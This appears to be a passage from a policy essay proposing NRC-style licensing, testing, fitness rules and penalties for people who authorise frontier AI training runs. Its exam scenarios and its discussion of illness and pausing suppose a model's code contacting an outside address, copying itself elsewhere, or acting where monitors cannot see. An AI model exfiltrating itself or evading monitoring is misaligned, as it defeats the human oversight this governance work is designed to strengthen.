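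### Cheating at Three Mile Island

Section 55.49 forbids any activity that compromises an application, test or examination, regardless of intent and even if someone detects the problem before it affects the result. Under NUREG-1021, anyone at the company who learns the contents of a licensing examination signs a security agreement beforehand and again afterwards, and may not teach or coach the candidates in between.

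The best-documented case of cheating came in April 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island's second reactor, when staff at the undamaged first reactor were taking NRC examinations as part of the effort to restart it. *TMI-1 Restart Board Partial Initial Decision on Cheating* (Kenneke, 1982), a summary for the NRC's commissioners, reports that a consultant grading the senior operator papers noticed similar and sometimes identical answers from two shift supervisors. Both men admitted cheating and resigned at the company's request.

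After the hearings that followed, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Partial Initial Decision* (1982) identified four cheaters with certainty: the two supervisors, and two operators who had copied on the company's own requalification tests. The plant's operating engineer had also answered a candidate's question at a coffee machine during the April examinations. In a 1979 case, a supervisor at the second reactor had handed in a colleague's work as his own, and the station manager had falsely certified him for licence renewal.

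The evidence was often hard to interpret. Three people misspelt "challenge" in the same way on a company quiz, and the board concluded that two of them had probably cooperated but could not decide about the third. Another pair gave nearly identical answers because they had memorised the same training material. A law professor whom the board appointed to hear the evidence concluded that the manager of operations had deliberately kept a supervisor out of the examination room, but the board rejected that finding as not credible.

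Kenneke estimated that about 10% of operators had cheated. The board saw no safety consequences, partly because the NRC had re-examined every candidate in October 1981 under much stricter conditions. The board also found that the company had managed its training and testing badly, and it proposed a fine and new licence conditions. An NRC appeal board later recorded that three groups had appealed against the rulings that allowed a restart. In May 1985 a licensing panel accepted that the company had responded appropriately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Three Mile Island Training Program Found Adequate*.

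The graders caught these people because candidates wrote answers in their own words; on a multiple-choice paper, identical correct answers would not be evidence of cheating. Cheating on an authoriser's examination could be harder to prevent, since frontier training teams are small and the people able to write good questions are likely to work beside the candidates. A regulator would probably need question writers from outside the developer.

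### A language model sits the examination

In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (July 2026), Hwang, Lee and Alam tested an AI model on the NRC's Generic Fundamentals Examination, a fifty-question multiple-choice paper on components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. The NRC discontinued this examination in March 2022, and fundamentals questions now form part of each plant's own examination. The evaluation covered all fourteen papers from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, with 697 usable questions.

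The model was Gemma 4 31B, which has public weights and runs on a single workstation. The researchers tested it in eight configurations. In some, they supplied passages from Department of Energy handbooks with each question, splitting the handbooks in two ways. In others, they trained the model further on 3,577 old NRC questions, each with an explanation by a stronger model. Two configurations also included handbook passages in that training.

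| Configuration | Questions correct | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| Original model, with handbook passages (two versions) | 62.3% and 64.6% | 0 and 0 |
| Further training only | 75.6% | 4 |
| Further training, with handbook passages (two versions) | 77.6% and 79.8% | 5 and 8 |
| Further training that included the passages (two versions) | 75.5% and 77.5% | 4 and 5 |

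Eight passes out of fourteen is roughly what one would expect from a borderline candidate. Someone with an 80% chance of getting each question right will pass a fifty-question paper about 58% of the time, while someone with a 90% chance will pass about 99% of the time. Hwang and colleagues likewise conclude that their model came close to the standard without reliably meeting it.

The result has other limits. Forty of the fifty questions on each paper came directly from a public question bank. The researchers removed exact matches from the training set, but close variants remained. Leaving out 93 suspect questions hardly changed the best configuration's score, though it then passed nine papers. The researchers tested one model family and trained each version once, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Larger models would probably do better. The study did not include an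 operating test or questions on emergency procedures.

The study suggests that public question banks can undermine written tests in general. Old questions and worked explanations raised the model's score from 52% to 76%, although it had no experience of a plant. A person can also revise from old papers, but still has to pass the operating test. The NRC also has reservations about the old bank, and Anderson advises examination writers to use its questions cautiously because they are not specific to a plant and some are too easy or badly constructed. An authoriser's examination would need fresh questions and a supervised room, since a candidate at home could ask a model for the answers.

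An examiner could infer even less from a written pass if an AI system sought to take the authoriser's place. When a person answers 80% of the questions correctly, the examiner can assume a good deal about her, because she has also spent years around a plant and her knowledge tends to be consistent across topics. A model's abilities can be much less even. In this study, further training without handbook passages raised the score on text-only questions from 47% to 78%, while the score on questions with a diagram fell from 71% to 65%. The fall may be due to chance, as there were only 136 diagram questions, but it suggests that a pass should lapse whenever the developer changes the weights. The waiting periods after failure would also be much less effective, because a developer could prepare fifty slightly different versions, test them all, and put forward whichever passed.

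### An outline examination for an authoriser

Designing the examination would start with an analysis of the authoriser's job. Under the definition sketched earlier, the authoriser approves the start of a covered run and decides on material changes to it. Anyone may stop the run, but the authoriser should know when to do so. The examination could test these three decisions.

| Part | Subject | Sample task |
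|---|---|---|
| Written, knowledge | Evaluation results | Judge whether a capability test supports approval, and what it left out |
| Written, knowledge | Stop conditions | Find the events in a day's logs that require a halt |
| Written, knowledge | Security state | Work out who can copy the weights, and how recent the evidence of network isolation is |
| Written, limits | The developer's safety framework | Match a capability to the safeguards it requires, and check that they exist |
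| Written, limits | The law | Decide whether a changed plan needs fresh approval |
| Walkthrough | The developer's own tools | Add up the computing in four linked jobs, or halt a run that restarts itself |
| Simulated run | Two one-hour scenarios | Respond to injected faults while colleagues press for a decision |

A *safety framework* is a developer's own statement of which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which safeguards each one calls for.

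A question on evaluation results might describe a developer whose framework requires extra security once a model can solve half of a set of biology tasks. The latest checkpoint solved 12 of 40, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%. The testers ran the model without web search, which the finished product will have. The candidate should see that chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 30% and 50%, but that the missing tool might, and should ask for another test before approving more training.

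The marking could follow the NRC's, with 80% needed overall and at least 70% on the questions about limits. If only the overall score counted, an excellent engineer could pass without knowing when they have to refuse.

The walkthrough would use the developer's actual scheduler, with dummy jobs. One task could test what the candidate does when the normal method of pausing a run fails. The recovery software would treat the pause as a fault and restart the job, and the candidate would have to find and disable the automatic restart.

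In the simulated run, the candidate takes over on the twentieth day of training. A machine fails and the job restarts, but the job's fingerprint has changed because somebody merged a new data source while it was down. Twenty minutes later, a program written by the model contacts an address outside the cluster. An instructor playing a vice-president sends a message about the cost of idle chips and asks for approval within five minutes. The critical tasks would need limits as definite as the NRC's. For example, the candidate could be required to suspend, within three minutes of the alert, every job that can execute the model's code. A requirement to "respond promptly to the outside connection" would be too vague.

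The other scenario should include a harmless fault, such as a broken monitor that falsely shows the model's error climbing. Otherwise, a candidate who halts everything could pass, and his employer would soon stop putting him on duty.

Nobody would hold the licence when the first examinations took place, so the regulator could adapt the NRC's waiver for recent experience and exempt a few people who have run large training jobs. But those people would have learned the habits that the licence is supposed to improve. It would be safer to waive only the written part and make everyone take the simulated run.

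### Whether anyone could write the examination

Critics could object, as they did to the failed attempt to license software engineers, that there is no settled body of knowledge to test candidates on. Reactor theory rests on decades of physics, whereas specialists disagree about how to judge a model's danger from a given evaluation result, so an examiner could end up testing whether candidates share the examiner's opinions.

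The NRC faces a milder form of this problem with new reactor designs. Its draft guidance in *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* covers how staff would consider applicants' proposals for methods other than those in NUREG-1021. More importantly, much of a reactor examination concerns one plant's equipment, limits and procedures, which its owner has written down. A developer can write down its stop conditions too, and an examiner can check whether a candidate knows them without deciding whether they are the right ones. Where specialists disagree, the examiner can ask what a test did not measure. This answers the objection for most of the outline, but not for the hardest judgement, which is whether a model is safe enough to train further. A pass would show that the authoriser understands the developer's rules, but those rules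 might be poor.

The simulator is a harder problem. Engineers can check a reactor simulator against the plant and the physics, but no one has a comparable model of how a frontier training run will respond to a new data mix. Arguably, though, an authoriser mostly needs to practise approving, refusing and stopping runs. For those decisions, the simulator has to reproduce the logs, alerts and messages the authoriser would see, which a developer could take from past runs and modify by inserting faults. The NRC already allows part-task and limited-scope simulators, subject to its approval.

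However, a recording cannot show what would have happened if the candidate had lowered the learning rate. A small live run can, and a two-hour exercise on 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example would use about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below the proposed threshold for new work. But a small run may not behave like a large one. Examiners could therefore assess decisions to stop or refuse with some confidence, and decisions about steering a run with much less confidence.

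AI evaluation methods also change too quickly for the NRC's pace of revision. Revision 12 of NUREG-1021 took effect in 2022, and Anderson reports that the NRC's review of the revision's effectiveness will continue through 2027. An exam on evaluation methods written on that timetable would be out of date before most candidates took it. Even with requalification every two years, an authoriser would be working from old material much of the time.

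A regulator could test lasting knowledge separately from knowledge that soon goes out of date. Knowing how to read a test result, when to distrust a log and who has authority to approve a change will probably stay useful for years. The current thresholds, tools and evaluation results belong in a short test before each covered run, based on that run's plan. An hour of the authoriser's time costs little compared with a month of a 100,000-chip cluster. The regulator could not approve every test in advance, so it would have to inspect a sample afterwards, and it might not notice for a while that a developer's test was too easy. The reactor rules offer a small precedent, since they require a simulator used for trainees' manipulations to match the most recent fuel load.

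### Too few launches to stay in practice

The NRC's minimum of 56 or 60 hours a quarter suits a reactor that runs nearly all the time. A developer might start only a few covered runs a year, and approving one might take a day or two of reading. If only launches counted, hardly any authoriser would stay active.

Counting time on duty during a run would help licence holders accumulate hours. A 100-day run lasts 2,400 hours, so five licence holders sharing it around the clock would each be on duty for 480 hours. But most of those hours would involve no decisions, and monitoring a run that is going well does little to prepare someone to refuse one that should not go ahead. A developer with one such run a year would also have no run to monitor for the other 265 days.

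Simulated launches would have to make up for the lack of real ones. The regulator could require each licence holder to complete two every quarter, one that they should approve and one that they should refuse, without telling them which is which. These sessions would also have to count towards active status. Otherwise, everyone's status would have lapsed after 265 idle days, and because the NRC's route back to duty requires 40 hours under the direction of another licence holder, nobody would be qualified to direct the others or to approve the next run.

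## Medical fitness, sobriety, fatigue and trustworthiness

An authoriser who has passed every test may still arrive for duty ill, drunk or exhausted, or may be planning to sell the model. The NRC addresses comparable risks at reactors through four sets of requirements, which apply to different groups of people.

| Requirement | What it guards against | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness (10 CFR 55.21 to 55.33) | Incapacity or error at the controls | Operators and senior operators |
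| Sobriety (55.53 and Part 26) | Impairment by alcohol or drugs | Licence holders and many other plant workers |
| Working hours (Part 26) | Fatigue | Operators, maintenance workers, guards and a few others |
| Trustworthiness (73.56) | Sabotage by an insider | Anyone who enters the plant's protected areas without an escort |

### The physician's examination

Under Part 55 in the eCFR, the NRC must find that an applicant's health will not impair her work as an operator or lead to errors that endanger the public. It bases this finding on the employer's medical certificate, Form 396. If she falls short of the standard, the employer can send the NRC the medical evidence and ask for a conditional licence, which might require her to wear glasses or to work only when another qualified person is present. An applicant rejected on health grounds can submit a new medical report at any time, without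 the waiting periods that follow a failed licensing examination.

If a licence holder later develops a permanent physical or mental condition that takes her below the standard, the company must notify the NRC within 30 days of learning of the diagnosis. In February 1994 the NRC alerted companies to recent lapses, including failures to notice or report that operators' eyesight no longer met the standard.

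The detailed criteria are in ANSI/ANS-3.4, *Medical Certification and Monitoring of Personnel Requiring Operator Licenses* (2013), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the American Nuclear Society. It covers physical and mental health, methods of examination, and monitoring while the licence lasts. The NRC's *Medical Evaluation of Licensed Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014) announced guidance endorsing that edition.

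In an older letter, the NRC explained that a condition that might impair judgement or coordination could be enough to refuse a licence. A control room operator may have only minutes to respond to a loss of cooling. The danger continues after the reactor is shut down, because the fuel still produces heat and somebody has to keep cooling it.

### When an authoriser falls ill

If an authoriser approves the 100-day run from the earlier example and has a stroke an hour later, the run continues as planned, and her illness makes the plan no more dangerous. The developer cannot make material changes to the run until a deputy takes over. That may delay the developer, but it harms nobody outside the company.

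An illness could cloud someone's judgement before they approve a training run. A medical examination every two years might miss the illness, and a second person who read the same plan would have a better chance of catching any resulting mistake.

The person on duty during the run is in a position more like a reactor operator's. If a program written by the model contacts an outside address, she may have to suspend jobs within minutes, and she cannot do so if she has collapsed. But the developer could require her to acknowledge every serious alert within three minutes, and have the scheduler pause the run if she doesn't. A paused run needs no supervision. If finding a replacement took an hour, the cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 100,000 chip-hours, worth $200,000 at an assumed price of $2 each. That is expensive, but sudden illness would rarely cause such a pause.

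Pausing a training run would not stop a program that has already copied itself to a machine elsewhere. Someone would have to trace the copy and contact the machine's owner, so the developer needs a second person on call in case the operator falls ill. This would protect the public better than a medical examination, which cannot predict most sudden illnesses.

Disability law would also make a medical bar harder to impose. The Americans with Disabilities Act lets an employer require medical examinations of existing staff only if the examinations are job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer may exclude someone who poses a "direct threat", which means a significant risk to health or safety that reasonable adjustments cannot remove. A developer acting alone would struggle to show that an authoriser with epilepsy poses such a risk, because a deputy or an automatic pause would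 remove it.

A developer could more easily defend a medical standard if a federal licensing rule required it. In *Albertson's v. Kirkingburg* (1999), the Supreme Court allowed a grocery company to hold a truck driver to the federal eyesight standard even though he had obtained a waiver. The regulator would still have to justify its own standard, because the Rehabilitation Act forbids federal agencies to discriminate against disabled people in their programmes. A mental health standard would be especially hard to defend and could do harm, because people who might lose a licence over a diagnosis have a reason to avoid seeing a doctor.

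The medical rule would make sense for AI if one particular person had to act within minutes, nobody else could take over in time, and no automatic action was safe. Training runs will rarely meet those conditions, but large deployments might. If a model were directing ambulances or balancing an electricity grid, switching it off could kill people, so somebody would have to take over and run the service by hand. A regulator could reasonably copy the Part 55 medical rules for that person, including the conditional licence, but would have no reason to apply them to the executive who approved the deployment months earlier.

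### Alcohol and drugs

Section 55.53 forbids licence holders to drink alcohol inside a power plant's protected area or to use, possess or sell illegal drugs. They also may not do licensed work while under the influence of anything that could impair them, including prescription and over-the-counter medicines. Licence holders at power plants must take part in their employer's testing programme under Part 26 of the NRC's rules, and a failed test can lead to suspension of the licence. Those at research reactors must take part only if their facility has a programme.

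Random testing is the most intrusive part. The number of tests each year must equal at least half the number of workers, and the draw may pick some people twice and others not at all. If every worker is in every draw, each has about a 39% chance of at least one test in a year. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would cut the rate to 25% for most plant employees, which would lower that chance to about 22%. It would keep the 50% rate for licensed operators, security staff, the people who run the testing, and supervisors of safety-related work.

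The proposal would also let companies use saliva samples for all tests. Between 25% and 30% of drug-testing violations each year are attempts to cheat, mostly by workers who hand in urine that is not their own. This is harder to do with saliva because a collector can watch the worker give the sample.

In March 2026, Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* reported that the NRC expected to meet a presidential deadline of 23 November for its new rules. The proposal on testing was apparently still pending in October, when a rule on demonstration reactors became the first major reactor rule finalized under the same presidential order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

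It would be easy to forbid AI staff to approve or supervise a covered run while impaired, and there is no obvious good objection. The case for random testing is much weaker. Approving a run is slow enough for colleagues to notice that something is wrong, and a urine test can detect cannabis days after its effects have worn off. Under Part 26, testing also serves as evidence that a worker is trustworthy and reliable, but weekend drug use is poor evidence about whether someone will read an evaluation report carefully.

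Random testing would also be predictable in a small team. With six licence holders, a 50% rate means three tests a year, and after the third everyone could guess that there would be no more until January. The NRC has the same worry about future plants with few staff, and would require them to join a shared pool from which an outside administrator picks names throughout the year. AI developers could also share a pool.

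Staff who are on call at home are harder to test. The NRC's proposal would allow assessments by video when a supervisor suspects impairment, but only if a trained colleague is in the room with the person and can, for example, smell alcohol on their breath. An engineer at home has no such colleague. A developer could have the engineer on duty work in an office, as plant operators work on site, and test her if a colleague suspects impairment. It could hold off on random tests until there is evidence that drug or alcohol problems affect AI staff's work.

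### Hours of work

Fatigue is far more common than stroke or drunkenness, and overnight training runs are bound to cause some. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Work hours* limits covered workers to 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days. They must have ten hours off between work periods, or eight when a crew is changing its schedule, and a 34-hour break in every nine days. The company must also either give workers a minimum number of days off, such as an average of 2.5 a week for operators on 12-hour shifts, or keep their average week to 54 hours over a period of up to six weeks. The rules on days off and average hours are looser during the first 60 days of an outage, when the reactor is shut down for work.

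A company can waive the limits for an individual in some circumstances, but the eCFR rules require it to assess that person face to face no more than four hours before the extra work starts. The June proposal would add an exception for emergencies such as severe storms that keep staff on site. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies could then use other fatigue controls for up to 60 days.

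The limits do not cover everyone whose mistakes could matter. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* gives the example of an engineer who calculates the load on an emergency generator. She may make a mistake when tired, but another engineer must check her work and a third person must approve it. The NRC therefore applied the limits only to workers with hands-on tasks, whose mistakes could do harm more immediately. A summary table from NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, lists people who direct the operation of important equipment as covered, but only if they do so on site.

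By that reasoning, the limits should apply to whoever is on duty and able to stop a run. Routine failures alone could disrupt that person's sleep. The lower estimate for the 100,000-chip cluster was 18 restarts a day, or six in an eight-hour night. If a third of those needed attention, the person on duty would wake twice. If a serious alert then came at five in the morning, they would already have learned to expect a broken machine.

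The limits would not require many people. A week has 168 hours, so three people sharing the duty would average 56 hours each, just over the 54-hour limit, and four would average 42. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, an extra engineer at $1 million a year would cost as much as five hours of the cluster.

A rule for AI staff should count any call in which an authoriser makes a licensed decision as work, even if she takes it at home. Under the nuclear rule, the company can ignore unscheduled work off site, such as advice by telephone, if it totals no more than about 30 minutes in one break. Suppose an authoriser finishes work at seven in the evening and gets a call at two in the morning. If the call takes 25 minutes, it doesn't count and she can start again at eight. If it takes an hour, it counts as work, and she has had only seven hours off instead of the required ten. But she can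 approve a dangerous change to the training data in 25 minutes.

Letting such decisions wait until morning would be better still. The run can usually continue, or restart, with the old data and code. If it could not, pausing the cluster from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. would cost $1.2 million at the same price, so the authoriser would be under pressure to decide half asleep. For approvals made in working hours, a second licensed reader would do more good than a limit on hours, because the authoriser's decision is final and nobody else would have a chance to catch a tired mistake.

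### Access to the weights

The trustworthiness rule is separate from the operator's licence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56) requires "high assurance" that people with unescorted access are trustworthy and reliable. The company checks their identity, employment, credit and criminal history, and arranges a psychological assessment. According to the NRC's *Access Authorization* page, the purpose is to protect the plant against an insider who might sabotage it or interrupt its operation. The programme also covers contractors and vendors, because a worker such as a pipefitter can damage a plant without touching its controls.

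At an AI developer, the most valuable target for an insider is a copy of the model weights. An authoriser may never need access to the weights, while cluster administrators, researchers who run evaluations, and some of the compute host's staff may all be able to copy them. Vetting only launch licence holders would therefore miss most of the people who could steal a model. A thief also doesn't need to launch a covered run, because he can take a checkpoint from one that someone else approved.

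The case for vetting these people is stronger than the case for medical examinations. Theft can be impossible to undo, and the authoriser's examination does not guard against it, because a dishonest engineer may pass with full marks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* requires plants licensed under Part 53 to have their access programme working before they first load fuel. The equivalent deadline for a frontier run is before it produces the first checkpoint worth stealing.

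Developers rarely publish details of how they vet their staff, so it is hard to judge how much a legal requirement would add. Background checks are also poor at picking out rare offenders. Suppose 1,000 people can copy the weights and two would do so for money. A check that flags half of the would-be thieves and 3% of everyone else will flag one thief and about 30 honest people, and the other thief will keep his access. If the developer gave only 50 of the 1,000 access, chosen without regard to honesty, the expected number of thieves with access would fall from two to 0.1. Vetting 50 people thoroughly is also much cheaper than vetting 1,000.

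Vetting can also harm honest staff. Many AI researchers come from abroad, so their records may be harder to check, and an employer could treat family ties in a rival country as grounds for suspicion. An employer that judges reliability could also label someone unreliable for objecting to a training run. A regulator should therefore specify what the checks cover and give people a way to appeal.

Some workers could go unvetted if someone escorted them. The NRC's June proposal would let companies escort construction workers instead of enrolling them in a drug-testing programme. A developer could similarly supervise a contractor who replaces a disk, and encrypt the disk so that he could not read it. The same approach suits the developer's AI agents, which have no employment history to check. An agent could work with the model through an interface that returns answers but never the weights, and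 any export of the weights would need approval from two vetted people.

Vetting should therefore be a requirement for a permit to handle the weights, which an authoriser would need only if her work gave her access to them. The launch licence could ban working while impaired and limit the hours of people on duty during a run. It should include a medical standard only for staff who may have to take over from a deployed model within minutes.

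## Individual accountability: penalties, authority and the right to refuse

A developer can dismiss an authoriser who approves a run she should have refused, but another developer can hire her the following week. A regulator that licenses her can bar her from the work altogether. Whether that would make training runs safer depends on what the regulator punishes and how much say the authoriser really had.

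### What a licence holder can lose

Section 55.61 of the Code of Federal Regulations allows the NRC to revoke, suspend or modify an operator's licence. It can do so if she breaks a rule or if it learns something that would have justified refusing the licence, so she can lose it without having committed an offence. She must report a felony conviction to the NRC within 30 days. When she applies for renewal, the NRC considers any notices of violation and letters of reprimand in her file.

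Under section 55.71, the NRC can ask a court to order someone to stop breaking the rules, or to pay a civil penalty that the agency has imposed. Section 55.73 makes it a crime to wilfully break, or attempt or conspire to break, most of the rules that tell an operator what to do, including the bans on working without a licence and on cheating in an examination. The Atomic Energy Act allows up to two years in prison, or twenty if the offender meant to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign country.

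The NRC can also penalise people who hold no licence. Section 50.5 (eCFR, *Deliberate misconduct*) prohibits a plant's employees and contractors from deliberately causing the company to break the NRC's rules, or doing something that would have caused a violation if a colleague had not caught it in time. They also may not give the company or the NRC information they know is wrong or incomplete in a way that matters. Misconduct counts as deliberate if the person knows that the act breaks either the law or a company procedure. Someone who knowingly skips a company check can therefore be liable without knowing which federal rule the check was meant to satisfy.

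A similar rule for AI would cover several people whom a launch licence would miss. These could include an executive who has a bad evaluation result removed from a report, an engineer who splits a run to keep each part below the threshold, and a contractor who helps her. The developer would need to be under a legal duty, because the rule applies only to misconduct that puts the company in breach. With that duty in place, a government could punish individuals for deliberate wrongdoing without examining or licensing anybody. The case for licensing would therefore have to rest on what it adds: control over who does the work and the power to act against someone whose failure was not deliberate.

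### Whom the NRC penalises

The NRC has that power over licensed operators because their licences bind them personally to its rules. But in the August 2025 text of its Enforcement Policy, the NRC calls action against them for violations that were not wilful "rare". It normally cites the company for its employees' violations. If poor training or inadequate procedures caused the violation, the NRC typically takes no action against the employee.

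When the NRC considers penalising someone, it looks mainly at how serious the violation was and how senior the person is. It also considers whether they acted deliberately, what they gained, and whether they admitted the violation. A ban from nuclear work normally lasts no more than five years, but can be permanent in serious cases. The NRC does not normally fine individuals, although the law allows it to. It usually publishes its actions with the person's name, and the publicity may hurt them more than the notice of violation itself.

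The policy's examples of violations by licensed operators are mostly about fitness, attention and honesty, and none involves a sober, alert and honest operator who makes the wrong decision. In the most serious example, an operator who is drunk, drugged or too tired to work makes a procedural error that causes or worsens an emergency. Deliberately cheating to get a licence and drinking inside the protected area are one level below that, and inattention to duty is one level lower still.

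The NRC may have become somewhat stricter since then. An NRC notice (2026) announced a revised policy from 27 February that changes the guidance on individuals and the examples for reactor operators. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the changes as an attempt to strengthen the approach to individual misconduct.

The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 counts 73 escalated enforcement actions, 14 of them against individuals. "Escalated" normally means serious, but for individuals the NRC includes even the lowest of its four severity levels. An appendix describes 13 of the 14.

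| Reason | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rule on active status | 7 operators | Notices at the lowest severity level |
| Breaking the rules on alcohol, drugs or testing | 2 operators | Notices one level higher |
| Deliberate misconduct under section 50.5 | 1 | Notice one level higher |
| Breaches in work with radioactive materials, mainly radiography | 3 | Two notices one level higher, and a three-year ban |

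All seven notices about active status have the same date, so they probably came from one case. The nine operators were about one in 440 licence holders. None of the NRC's orders that year suspended or revoked an operator's licence.

The three-year ban went to a manager at a radiography company who had deliberately told a radiographer to work without the second qualified person that the rules require. An AI regulator would want the same power over an executive who pressed an engineer to start a run without the authoriser. Courts have also convicted two former employees of a testing company who had falsified calibration certificates for equipment used at nuclear plants, and banned one from nuclear work for two years and the other for five.

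Fines on companies were small. The NRC proposed 14 in 2024, totalling $188,000, and none was for a reactor. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports 12 fines totalling $203,400 for 2025, again with none for a reactor. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 2024 total would pay for about 56 minutes on the 100,000-chip cluster. Penalties of that size would have little effect on a developer, but losing a licence could end an authoriser's career.

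The NRC is also slow to act when it suspects wilful wrongdoing. In 2024 its investigators found evidence of wilfulness in nine of 50 cases. After an investigation ended, the NRC took another 229 days on average to issue an enforcement action. That is more than twice as long as the 100-day run in the earlier example, so an AI regulator would need the power to suspend an authoriser while it investigated.

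### Asleep at Peach Bottom

The NRC has sometimes been much tougher. In March 1987 it received a report that control room staff were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. On 31 March it ordered the owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to shut down the one reactor that was running and keep both shut. According to the order, operators, senior operators and shift supervisors had at times slept or been otherwise inattentive in the control room for at least five months, especially on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. The NRC also found that plant managers knew or should have known about it.

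In August 1988 the NRC proposed fines of $1.25 million for the company and between $500 and $1,000 each for more than thirty current and former operators. The company could not restart either reactor until 1989, and the lost output cost it far more than its fine.

Peach Bottom supports personal penalties in one respect. Anyone could see that a sleeping operator cannot watch a reactor, and any of the staff could have stayed awake or reported the others. But it is also evidence that a licence may not deter much, since the sleeping went on for months even though the operators could have lost their licences. The supervisors who should have stopped it were taking part or ignoring it, so the chance of a penalty must have seemed remote. The NRC forced the company to change with a shutdown order, which it issued under the plant's licence.

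### How the blame for Chernobyl moved

Early investigators of the Chernobyl accident blamed the operators, though the accident had much to do with the reactor's design. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. That August, Soviet experts gave their account at a meeting in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, relied on that account in a report published in September, known as INSAG-1. INSAG-1 put most of the blame on the operators, saying they had broken a series of operating rules. In 1987 a Soviet court convicted six of the plant's managers and staff and sentenced three of them to ten years in a labour camp.

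In 1992, after Soviet specialists had released much more information, INSAG published a revised account, INSAG-7, which gave much more weight to two features of the reactor. First, water in the core absorbed neutrons, so the chain reaction sped up when the water boiled away. Second, the control rods had graphite sections attached below them. If an operator inserted the rods from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing part of the rod arrived, so the emergency shutdown could raise the power there for a few seconds. INSAG-7 concluded that this effect may well have been decisive.

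Some of the actions the operators were blamed for also turned out to have broken no rule. INSAG-1 had criticised them for running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, but INSAG-7 found that no rule at the time forbade it. The operators did break a rule about how many control rods had to stay in the core, but the plant's documents didn't make clear that the rule was vital to a safe shutdown. The designers had known about the effect of the graphite since tests at another plant in 1983.

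INSAG-7 still treated the operators' actions as a major factor in the Chernobyl accident, and they had continued a test in conditions nobody had planned for. But an operator who pressed the shutdown button had every reason to think it would shut the reactor down. The first account came from the state that had designed the reactor, which had an interest in blaming the staff. A similar problem could arise with AI, because the developer usually has the logs and writes the first report after an incident. An AI regulator should get the logs itself before it suspends anyone.

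### Four claims behind personal accountability

The argument for holding an authoriser personally accountable depends on four claims:

1. She can foresee the harm.
2. She can prevent it.
3. The prospect of a penalty affects what she does.
4. The penalty doesn't simply shift blame to her from the company.

Foresight is the weakest of these for AI. An authoriser is no better than anyone else at predicting the sudden dangerous capabilities that worry Anderljung and colleagues, so it would make little sense to punish her because a model turned out to be more dangerous than every test had indicated. But she can know whether the required tests took place, whether someone checked the network isolation, and whether the plan in front of her matches the job in the scheduler. A regulator could fairly hold her responsible for knowing these things. The NRC similarly penalises operators for being drunk,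 asleep or dishonest, and mostly does not penalise them for their judgement.

A licence holder's ability to prevent harm depends on how the developer sets up its systems. If the scheduler will not start a covered run without her approval, she can prevent the run. She has less control once the run is under way, when the model may be doing something the monitors can't detect. Her responsibility should therefore be greatest for the decision to start, and afterwards should cover only what the monitors show her.

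The claim about penalties is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that executives ask an authoriser to approve a run that breaks the rules. If she agrees, she gets a bonus *B*, but with probability *p* the regulator finds out and she suffers a loss *L*. If she refuses, her employer pushes her out with probability *q*, at a cost to her of *J*. Considering only the money, she does better to refuse if

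p × L > B + q × J.

Suppose a licence holder would get a $200,000 bonus for approving a training run unlawfully, and would lose $2 million if the regulator caught her. If she refused, she would have a 30% chance of losing a job worth $1 million to her. Approving is then worth $500,000 to her before any penalty, so the regulator would have to catch at least a quarter of such approvals to deter her. If legal protection cut her chance of dismissal to 10%, catching 15% would be enough. These numbers are invented, and most people have other reasons not to break the law. But protecting people who refuse can deter unlawful approvals as much as penalties do, and the protection doesn't depend on the regulator catching anybody.

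The NRC's figures give no good estimate of *p*. Nine of about 3,950 operators received notices in 2024, but nobody knows how many broke a rule without receiving one. To the operators at Peach Bottom, *p* must have looked very small.

Penalties can also do harm. An authoriser who fears losing her licence over an honest mistake may refuse harmless runs, which is expensive, or, worse, hide the mistake. She may be the only person who knows that she misread a test result, and the developer needs to hear about it before the run has gone on for a week. The NRC's restraint over non-wilful violations therefore makes sense. An AI regulator could go further and promise not to suspend anyone for an honest mistake they report within a day.

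The fourth claim depends heavily on the regulator's habits. The NRC normally cites the company even when an employee acted wilfully. In August 2024 it cited the company that runs the Hatch plant in Georgia because a technician had falsified radiation survey records. A regulator short of money might pursue the employee instead, because a case against one engineer is much cheaper than a case against a large company with good lawyers. The NRC's practice of sparing employees whose managers failed them is only a policy, which it can change or ignore. A law on AI licences could make such a practice binding.

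### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish gave that name to people who take the blame for a system they barely control. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. But while the car's crumple zone protects the people inside, the operator protects the system and the company that built it.

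One of her examples is Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a lamp on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The lamp showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Many people blamed the operators for cutting back the emergency water supply, although the control room instruments had misled them about the state of the plant.

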